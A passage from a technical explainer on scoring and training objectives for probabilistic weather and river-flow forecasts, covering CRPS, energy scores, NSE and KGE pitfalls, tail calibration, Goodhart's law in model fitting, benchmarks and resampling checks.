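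Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with their modified MSE, which restored the strength of its storms without making the model probabilistic. To test whether the added detail responded to the weather or was just noise, they took groups of nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart, and scored each group as if it were a set of draws. The CRPS improved consistently, and the error of the nine forecasts' average hardly changed. The retrained model also gave more realistic extremes of surface wind. Retraining took about 26 days on one graphics processor, whereas training similar models from scratch takes about a year.

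Other developers train the network to produce random draws. The network receives random noise as an extra input, so two runs from the same weather give different maps, *z*₁ and *z*₂. At each point on the map, the objective is

½ (|*z*₁ − *y*| + |*z*₂ − *y*|) − ½ |*z*₁ − *z*₂|

The first part pulls both runs towards the observation, and the second rewards them for differing. Over many cases this estimates the CRPS, so the network does best by drawing from the true distribution at that point. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained with a version of this objective. The model beat the centre's physics-based set of forecasts for most variables and lead times. Several newer models use the same approach.

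*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) compares an earlier version of a climate model, trained on squared error, with a new version trained on the CRPS and a second probabilistic score. In rainfall patterns with wavelengths of roughly 220 to 400 kilometres, the smallest the model's grid can represent, the earlier version kept 36 per cent of the variance and the new one kept 86 per cent. The new version also gave the right frequency of days with more than 100 millimetres of rain, while the earlier version produced too few of the heaviest six-hour falls. The new version works in daily steps and the earlier one in six-hour steps, but that doesn't explain the gain in variance, because a six-hour version of the new model kept 94 per cent. McGibbon and colleagues also redesigned the network, so the change of training objective may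 not account for all of the gain.

### Right at every point but wrong together

They needed the second score because the CRPS, applied point by point, tends to leave too much small-scale noise. The mathematical reason, according to *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026), is that a sum of CRPS values over many points is no longer strictly proper for the whole map.

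The earlier river example shows how this happens. The flow is 13, a flood, on either Tuesday or Wednesday and 1 on the other day. A forecast that gives each day an even chance of 1 or 13 has the best possible CRPS on both days. But if the forecaster draws the two days independently, a quarter of the draws contain two floods and another quarter contain none. The energy score has the same form as the CRPS but uses the distance between whole sets of values, here pairs of days, instead of the difference between single values. The independent forecast gets a worse energy score, 5.12, than the correct forecast, which has exactly one flood in every draw and scores 4.24.

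*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) is a preliminary study that compares three such objectives by training the AIFS-CRPS model with each on 42 years of weather. One scored each grid point separately, one scored the whole map at once, and one scored small neighbourhoods with a little weight on the whole map. The three versions had broadly similar overall skill, though in the tropics the neighbourhood version did somewhat better and the whole-map version somewhat worse. In a second set of runs, every objective that scored large and small patterns separately made the maps more realistic. The choice among proper scores thus affected the texture of the maps more than it affected the standard measures of skill.

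A model can get the spread right over days but wrong over years. From the third day on, the spread of the new climate model's weather forecasts was within 4 per cent of their typical error. But when McGibbon and colleagues ran the model from 1940 to 2025, its global mean temperature varied too little from year to year, and it missed unusually warm years in particular. They advise against treating the model's spread as a measure of uncertainty about the climate until this is fixed.

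### Probabilistic river forecasts

*RiverFormer* predicts a distribution of river flow for each of the next seven days from the past year's weather and the current weather forecast. Each distribution is a mixture of three asymmetric Laplace distributions, which suits skewed flows. The model was trained on 3,616 gauges with the log score, but for comparison with other models its forecasts were reduced to single values and evaluated with the NSE, the KGE and a score for flood warnings. None of these tests the predicted spread, so a version whose distributions were far too narrow could have scored equally well.

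In *On the use of distribution-adaptive likelihood functions*, Vrugt, de Oliveira and colleagues (2022) used several strictly proper scores to choose between distributions for the errors of a river model. A distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal described the flow errors better. No single distribution was best on every score, so they treat the choice as another problem with several objectives. Every strictly proper score gives the true distribution the best expected score, but two such scores can rank imperfect distributions differently, just as two error measures for the mean can.

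### Wrong shapes and rare extremes

A predicted distribution can have the right mean and variance but the wrong shape. Suppose a modeller assumes a normal distribution with exactly the right mean and variance in the artificial example when *x* = 0. The forecast gives an 11 per cent chance of a negative flow. It puts the chance of a flow above 5 at about 1 in 6,000, when the true chance is 1 in 88. The average CRPS is only about 6 per cent worse than for the true distribution, and almost none of that difference comes from the error at high flows.

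Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found this weakness in forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. A forecast is calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen 10 per cent of the time. Their three kinds of model, all trained on the CRPS, were reasonably well calibrated overall but not for speeds above 12.5 metres per second, the top 2.5 per cent. They also trained one neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The versions had almost the same CRPS, but some were fairly reliable for strong winds and others were badly wrong.

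One remedy was to add a direct penalty for poor calibration in the tail. This improved the simplest model's tail calibration by 65 per cent but made its overall calibration 187 per cent worse. The gain in the tail was still larger in absolute terms, because the overall calibration error was so small to begin with. The other remedy was to give thresholds above 12.5 metres per second more weight in the CRPS. This improved tail calibration by 45 to 49 per cent in all three kinds of model and worsened the ordinary CRPS by less than 0.2 per cent, so it looks like the safer first choice.

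Wessel and colleagues would have preferred a higher threshold, since a wind of 12.5 metres per second often does no damage, but they had too few observations of stronger winds. River forecasters have the same difficulty. The *RiverFormer* comparison had 6,718 observed flood days at the level a river exceeds about every 18 months but only 92 at the 20-year level, so its ranking of the models was less certain for the rarer floods. A single gauge may provide no evidence at all. Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly chance of a certain flood at 1 per cent when the true chance is 2 per cent. The probability of 25 years without such a flood is then 78 per cent according to the forecast and 60 per cent in reality.

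More data would help with any particular threshold, but no proper score can check the whole tail. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that for any distribution there is another with a different kind of tail and an expected score arbitrarily close to the best. This is also true for the log score. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) shows that giving extra weight to high values in the CRPS doesn't remove the problem. An engineer who designs a dam for a 1,000-year flood therefore has to rely partly on assumptions about the shape of the tail.

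### Users who want one number

Many organisations still work with single predictions. WaterNSW, which operates dams and rivers across New South Wales, was using operational models that produced them in 2023. As a step towards probabilistic forecasts, Nguyen, Tuteja and colleagues compared three objective functions on seven of its catchments in *The influence of different objective functions in GR4J model-on-model performance*. One fitted moderate and high flows better, another low flows, and the third total volume, so WaterNSW would still have had to choose one.

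If such a user asks for one number, the forecaster should find out how it will be used and compute the number that suits that use from the distribution. If a shortage began to cost the water company nine times as much as a surplus, the company could switch from the 75th percentile to the 90th, which is 2.48 when *x* = 0, without recalibrating the model.

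## Checking whether a better score means a better model

A company that orders the 90th percentile of a predicted distribution relies on the model being right about days of high demand, and a good score doesn't guarantee that. When a model with a good score turns out to be poor, people often cite Goodhart's law. The law sometimes applies, but in other cases the optimiser has just found the model that scores best under the formula, and that problem needs a different remedy.

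### What counts as Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart's law" for cases where optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal. By this definition, the law applies to a model's score only if a high score was at first a sign of a good model and pushing the score higher made it stop being one.

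They distinguish four forms. Their examples come mostly from policy, teaching and wind measurement, so the parallels with river models in the last column are loose.

| Form | How the relationship breaks | Parallel in river modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it | The best of many parameter sets owes part of its lead to chance |
| Extremal | The proxy reaches values at which the usual relationship no longer holds | A higher NSE goes with more realistic variability among poor models, but not among good ones |
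| Causal | Someone intervenes in a way that changes the relationship | A modeller rescales the output to match the total volume, which then says nothing about whether evaporation is right |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | A consultant whose fee depends on an NSE of 0.8 picks easy test years |

Goodhart's original remark, from 1975, was about British monetary policy, where people can respond to a target. In an ordinary model fit, the optimiser has no aims of its own, and a river doesn't change because somebody has modelled it. The nearest equivalent in hydrology is in how researchers use scores. Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, warn that in studies of very many rivers the scores may "become a goal in themselves" while poor results on particular rivers go unnoticed.

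### When the objective rewards something else

Suppose an engineer fits a model with squared error and then finds that it predicts too few floods. The table shows how the NSE changes in the artificial example when a modeller shrinks or stretches the conditional mean, whose correlation with the outcomes is 0.61.

| Variability ratio | NSE |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 |
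| 1.0 | 0.23 |

Up to a ratio of about 0.6, models with a better NSE also have more realistic variability. Someone who had compared only poor models might therefore conclude that the NSE is a good guide to floods, but that conclusion would be wrong for the best models. This looks like the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

"Goodhart's law" is a misleading name for this conflict. The NSE measures squared error just as accurately at the top of the table as at the bottom, and we can tell in advance from its formula where the conflict begins. The same is true of the conflict between the NSE and the KGE, and largely true of the American models that matched annual peaks but reproduced the mean and the variability less well. The engineer needs a different objective or a predicted distribution, and a longer record or a less intensive search wouldn't help.

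### When errors cancel

Suppose a river carries 1, 1, 10, 1, 1 and 10 cubic metres per second on six days. Model D predicts the first flood 25 per cent too low and the other five days exactly. Model E makes the same mistake on the first flood and also predicts the second one 25 per cent too high.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 1, 1, 7.5, 1, 1, 10 | 1, 1, 7.5, 1, 1, 12.5 |
| Ratio of means | 0.90 | 1.00 |
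| Variability ratio | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Correlation | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| KGE | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| NSE | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Model E has a higher KGE than Model D, although it is never closer to the observations and is further off on one day. Its second error offsets the first in the mean and nearly offsets it in the standard deviation, while the correlation falls by only 0.03. Squared errors can't offset one another, so the NSE is higher for Model D. The modified KGE is also higher for Model E, but by less (0.92 against 0.89).

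Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023), in *When best is the enemy of good*, examined this effect in nine scores. They took an artificial record of two identical floods and multiplied each flood by 361 factors, from 0.44 to 2.29, in every combination, which gave 130,321 simulations. Whenever the first flood was wrong, the KGE and six related scores were best when the second flood was wrong in the opposite direction. The NSE and an index based on absolute errors were always best when the second flood was exactly right.

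The modified KGE, the non-parametric KGE and the diagnostic efficiency mildly rewarded errors that cancel out, the ordinary KGE did so moderately, and the Liu mean efficiency did so most. The Liu mean efficiency multiplies the correlation by the variability ratio, so a model with the right mean, a correlation of 0.5 and twice the observed variability gets a perfect score.

Cinkus and colleagues then compared two real models of the Unica springs in Slovenia over one year. One was a neural network and the other a model with three tanks.

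| | Neural network | Tank model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Variability ratio | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.92 |

These components give the tank model a KGE of about 0.87 and the network about 0.76. But the tank model greatly overestimated two floods and missed several small ones, and the sum of its absolute errors was 16 per cent larger than the network's. Cinkus and colleagues judged the network better by eye. It also scored better on the NSE, the non-parametric KGE and the absolute-error index. It scored better on the KGE only once the correlation was given four times the weight of the other two parts.

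They say they chose a tank simulation with strong cancellation, so the case shows that the problem can occur in practice but not how often it does. Their verdict also depends on what the model is used for. The network's output varied too little, which would bother an engineer who counts floods. In the six-day river example, a planner whose reservoir can hold both floods would rightly prefer Model E, because its total is exact.

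Cancelling errors are a closer example of Goodhart's law than a badly chosen objective is. If nobody has tuned a model, a correct total is some evidence that it handles most periods about right. An optimiser can reach the same total by underestimating one flood and overestimating another, and then the total is no longer evidence of this. The errors will probably not cancel in a year with a different mix of floods.

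### When a few days decide the score

Suppose a model predicts flow by multiplying rain by a single parameter, whose correct value is 1. On 100 wet days, the rain input and the flow are both 10. On another day, a storm produces a flow of 100, but the gauge catches only half of the rain, so the input is 50.

| Parameter | Squared error, 100 ordinary days | Squared error, storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
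| 1.0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1.2 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

The optimiser chooses 1.2, which improves the score by a fifth. The model will then predict 20 per cent too much water on the next 100 ordinary wet days, because of one faulty reading that probably won't recur.

Fitting a model to a limited record closely resembles the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The score on the record equals the long-run score plus noise, so searching for the best score also favors parameters that fit the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable with any inexact measure, though a longer record reduces the noise.

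Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling*, found that the NSE and the KGE are both very uncertain because the squared errors of river models have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors, though rare, are far more common than under a normal distribution. A few days can therefore determine the score. Knoben, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes*, give some figures from this and earlier work. In one basin, 10 of about 4,000 time steps accounted for about 70 per cent of the total error. Across 671 American basins, the uncertainty range of the NSE and the KGE was wider than 0.10 in most cases, yet many studies treat smaller differences as meaningful.

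### What heavy tails do to a proxy

Two mathematical papers ask how far anyone can push a proxy before the goal suffers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *G* is the goal, *M* is the measure and *ξ* is the gap between them. They imagine a large collection of candidates, keep only those with the highest *M*, and calculate what happens to *G* as the selection becomes stricter.

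A simple example shows why the tail of the gap between the measure and true quality matters. Suppose a million candidate models have true qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The measure equals the true quality, except that one candidate in 10,000 gets a bonus of 5 regardless of its quality.

| Candidates kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.95 |
| Top 1% | 0.99 |
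| Top 0.01% | 0.50 |

Moderate selection works very well. Under the strictest selection, only candidates with the bonus remain, and they are no better than a random choice.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for continuous distributions. They first assume that the gap is independent of the goal. When both are normal, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the selected candidates falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the gap is exponential, the expected goal rises to a plateau. When the gap follows a power law, a distribution in which huge values are much more likely, the expected goal rises at first and then drops back to the average of all candidates. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the gap, the measure remains an excellent guide to the goal.

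For heavy-tailed gaps, they suggest that keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can do harm, where *ρ* is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14 per cent. The rule is very rough. In one of their examples, where the goal also had a power-law tail, it gives a limit of about one candidate in 256, but the harm began only at about one in four million.

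In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent. If both are normal and the goal varies more, the expected goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1 and the gap a variance of 0.25, each rise of 1 in a high selection threshold raises the expected goal by about 0.8 if the two are uncorrelated, 0.71 if their covariance is 0.25, and 1 if it is −0.25.

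They also study a heavy-tailed gap that tends to be large where the goal is low. In this example, strict selection drives the goal to its lowest possible value, and surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by about 4 when the tail parameter is 3 and by about 16 when it is 5 (the lighter tail). So a heavy tail makes serious harm possible, but the speed of the decline also depends on how the gap and the goal are related.

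### Whether this applies to fitted models

For calibration, let *G* be the NSE that a parameter set would achieve over very many future years and *M* its NSE on the record. These results apply only if the gap between *G* and *M* is heavy-tailed across parameter sets. Heavy-tailed daily errors, like those Clark and colleagues found, don't ensure this, because a misread flood may lower the score of nearly every parameter set by a similar amount and leave their ranking much the same.

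Where the gap is large, the score on the record would also have to be higher than the long-run score. Since the NSE can't exceed 1, the score on the record can be much higher only if the long-run score is very low, for example −5 against 0.8 on the record. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss measures without a long upper tail, but they point out that the gap and the goal are then probably not independent, so their theorems don't apply. Majka and El-Mhamdi's results cover only two kinds of dependence.

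Finally, the search would have to reach such parameter sets. GR4J, with four parameters, has fewer ways to fit ten years of flow well and then fail completely than a neural network with many thousands of weights. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that nobody yet knows which distribution over parameters best describes a model after heavy optimisation, and they leave the application to overfitting as an open question.

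For now, a modeller can learn more from a direct test than from the theorems. The modeller saves the parameters at intervals during the search and scores each set on years left out of the fit. Further optimisation is a waste of time if the score on those years levels off, and it makes the model worse if that score falls while the score on the years used in the fit keeps rising.

### Components, percentiles and unused scores

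The remaining checks apply to the finished model, and it makes sense to begin with the ones that take only a few minutes.

The first check is to look at the ratio of means, the variability ratio and the correlation separately. A KGE of 0.8 can come from a correlation of 0.8 or from a fifth of the water missing, with the other components perfect in each case, and these faults need different repairs. The next check is to repeat the calculation for separate seasons or years. If errors are cancelling, the ratio of means is close to 1 overall but not in the parts. Model E, for example, has a ratio of 1.00 over the six days, but 0.79 over the first three and 1.21 over the last three.

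The next check is to sort the predictions and the observations separately and compare their percentiles, including the 1st and the 99th. If the low percentiles are too high and the high ones too low, the predictions vary too little. This is expected in a model of the conditional mean, but it is a failure if the user needs to count floods or dry days. Negative predicted flows are a failure whatever the model is used for. Sorting discards the dates, so this check can't detect errors in timing, which is why the correlation check comes first.

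To check a predicted distribution, the modeller counts how often the outcome exceeds each predicted percentile. If 25 per cent of outcomes exceed the predicted 90th percentile, a company that orders that amount will run short two and a half times as often as it planned. The modeller should also count high predictions separately, because a forecast can be reliable overall but not at the extremes, as with the British wind speeds.

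The third check uses scores that played no part in the fit. These should measure something different from the objective, so the NSE on the same record adds nothing after a fit on squared error. The error in low-flow days or in the volume of each flood would be more useful. It is a warning sign if the objective keeps improving by small amounts while the other scores get much worse. A score can no longer serve as a check if the modeller has adjusted the output to make it right, as with a correction factor for the mean.

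### Simple benchmarks

A high score may reflect the difference between the river's seasons more than the model's skill. Suppose a river's flow is 1 and 3 on two days in the dry season and 9 and 11 on two days in the wet season. A model that always predicts the seasonal average, 2 or 10, has an NSE of 0.94, although it predicts none of the variation within a season.

Modellers can guard against misleading scores by also scoring simple benchmarks on the same days. One benchmark is the average flow for each day of the year. Another takes the rainfall, scales it to the share that usually reaches the river, then smooths and delays it. A detailed model fails the test if it scores no better than these.

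Gründemann and colleagues compared the US National Water Model with 17 such benchmarks on about 4,900 rivers. They set up the benchmarks on the same five years that the model's developers had used for calibration, then tested the model and the benchmarks on up to 37 other years. The best benchmark had a higher KGE than the model on about 30 per cent of the rivers used for calibration, and on almost half of the others, where the developers had transferred parameters from elsewhere. Some of the rivers where the benchmark did better were in regions where the model's scores looked acceptable.

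The comparison puts the model at some disadvantage. For each river, Gründemann and colleagues compared it with whichever of the 17 benchmarks scored best in the test years. They also used daily averages, whereas forecasters mainly use the model for floods that develop within hours. The result depends on the score too. With the NSE, the model beat every benchmark on 79 per cent of the calibrated rivers, instead of about 70 per cent.

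Seibert, Vis and Pool (2026), in *Setting the Bar*, propose comparing a model's score with a lower and an upper benchmark. The lower benchmark is the average of the flows from running the HBV model with 1,000 random parameter sets, and the upper benchmark is HBV calibrated on the river. They reject fixed pass marks because an uncalibrated model can already reach an NSE of 0.8 in some humid or snowy catchments.

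A modeller can see where a score falls between the two benchmarks. If the lower benchmark is 0.80 and the upper one is 0.90, an NSE of 0.82 is only a fifth of the way up. If they are 0.10 and 0.65, an NSE of 0.60 is about nine tenths of the way up. The upper benchmark is what HBV can achieve, so a better model may exceed it.

### Resampling whole years

If one model scores 0.02 better than another, the difference may depend on a single flood. To check, Gründemann and colleagues draw whole years at random from the record, allowing repeats, to build a new record of the same length, then compute the score on it. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Drawing single days would break up floods and droughts and make the score look more certain than it is.

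Knoben and colleagues applied this method to 36 models on 559 American rivers. When they picked the model with the highest KGE on each river, almost every model was the best on at least one. They then treated a model as equivalent to the best if its score fell within the uncertainty range of the best model's score. By that standard, 4 models were enough for 95 per cent of the rivers and 10 were enough for all of them.

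This rule probably treats too many models as equal. Both models are scored on the same floods, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose one model scores between 0.60 and 0.80 in different resamples, and another always scores 0.03 higher on the same years. Their ranges overlap almost completely, but the second model is reliably better on this record. Computing the difference between the two scores in each resample is therefore more informative. If that difference changes sign in a third of the resamples, it is too weak to justify choosing one model over the other.

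Resampling matters less when the differences are large. In the comparison of the National Water Model with the benchmarks, the two ranges didn't overlap on most rivers. Resampling can't show how a model would handle a flood larger than any in the record.

### Wet and dry years left out of the fit

The most demanding check is to fit the model on wet years and test it on dry ones, then swap them. A model that balances its errors over the whole record will usually fail this check. Typically, its ratio of means is close to 1 in the fitting years but, say, 1.3 in dry test years or 0.8 in wet ones. This pattern suggests that the model stores or evaporates the wrong amount of water, which a new objective may not fix.

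The NSE can mislead when a modeller computes it separately for wet and dry periods. In *The divide and measure nonconformity* (2024), Klotz, Gauch and colleagues give an example of a model with an NSE of 0.77 over one period, 0.75 over a large flood that follows, and 0.80 over both together. They prove that the overall NSE can't be lower than the lowest NSE among the parts, but it can be higher than all of them.

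In the four-day river, for example, each season's flows are 1 above or below their average, so the variance is 1. Predicting each season's average gives a mean squared error (MSE) of 1, which makes the NSE 0 in both seasons. Over all four days the MSE is still 1, but the variance is 17 because the seasons differ so much, and the NSE is 1 − 1/17, or 0.94.

For a river in a dry region, Klotz and colleagues found an overall NSE above 0.7, even though the NSE was below zero in four individual years. Much of this gap came from the low variance in those years rather than from worse predictions. The KGE behaves similarly, but plain averages such as the MSE or the CRPS don't, because the average for the whole always lies between the averages for the parts.

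To compare wet and dry years, a modeller should therefore use the MSE, or divide it by one fixed variance, such as that of the fitting period, so that the comparison depends only on the errors. Large floods still produce larger squared errors, so a higher MSE in wet years isn't a failure unless a simple benchmark does better in the same years.

The test years also become a less reliable check each time someone uses them to choose between models. A modeller who tries ten objectives and keeps the one that does best in the dry years has in effect fitted the model to those years too. It helps to set aside one wet year and one dry year at the start and score only the final model on them.
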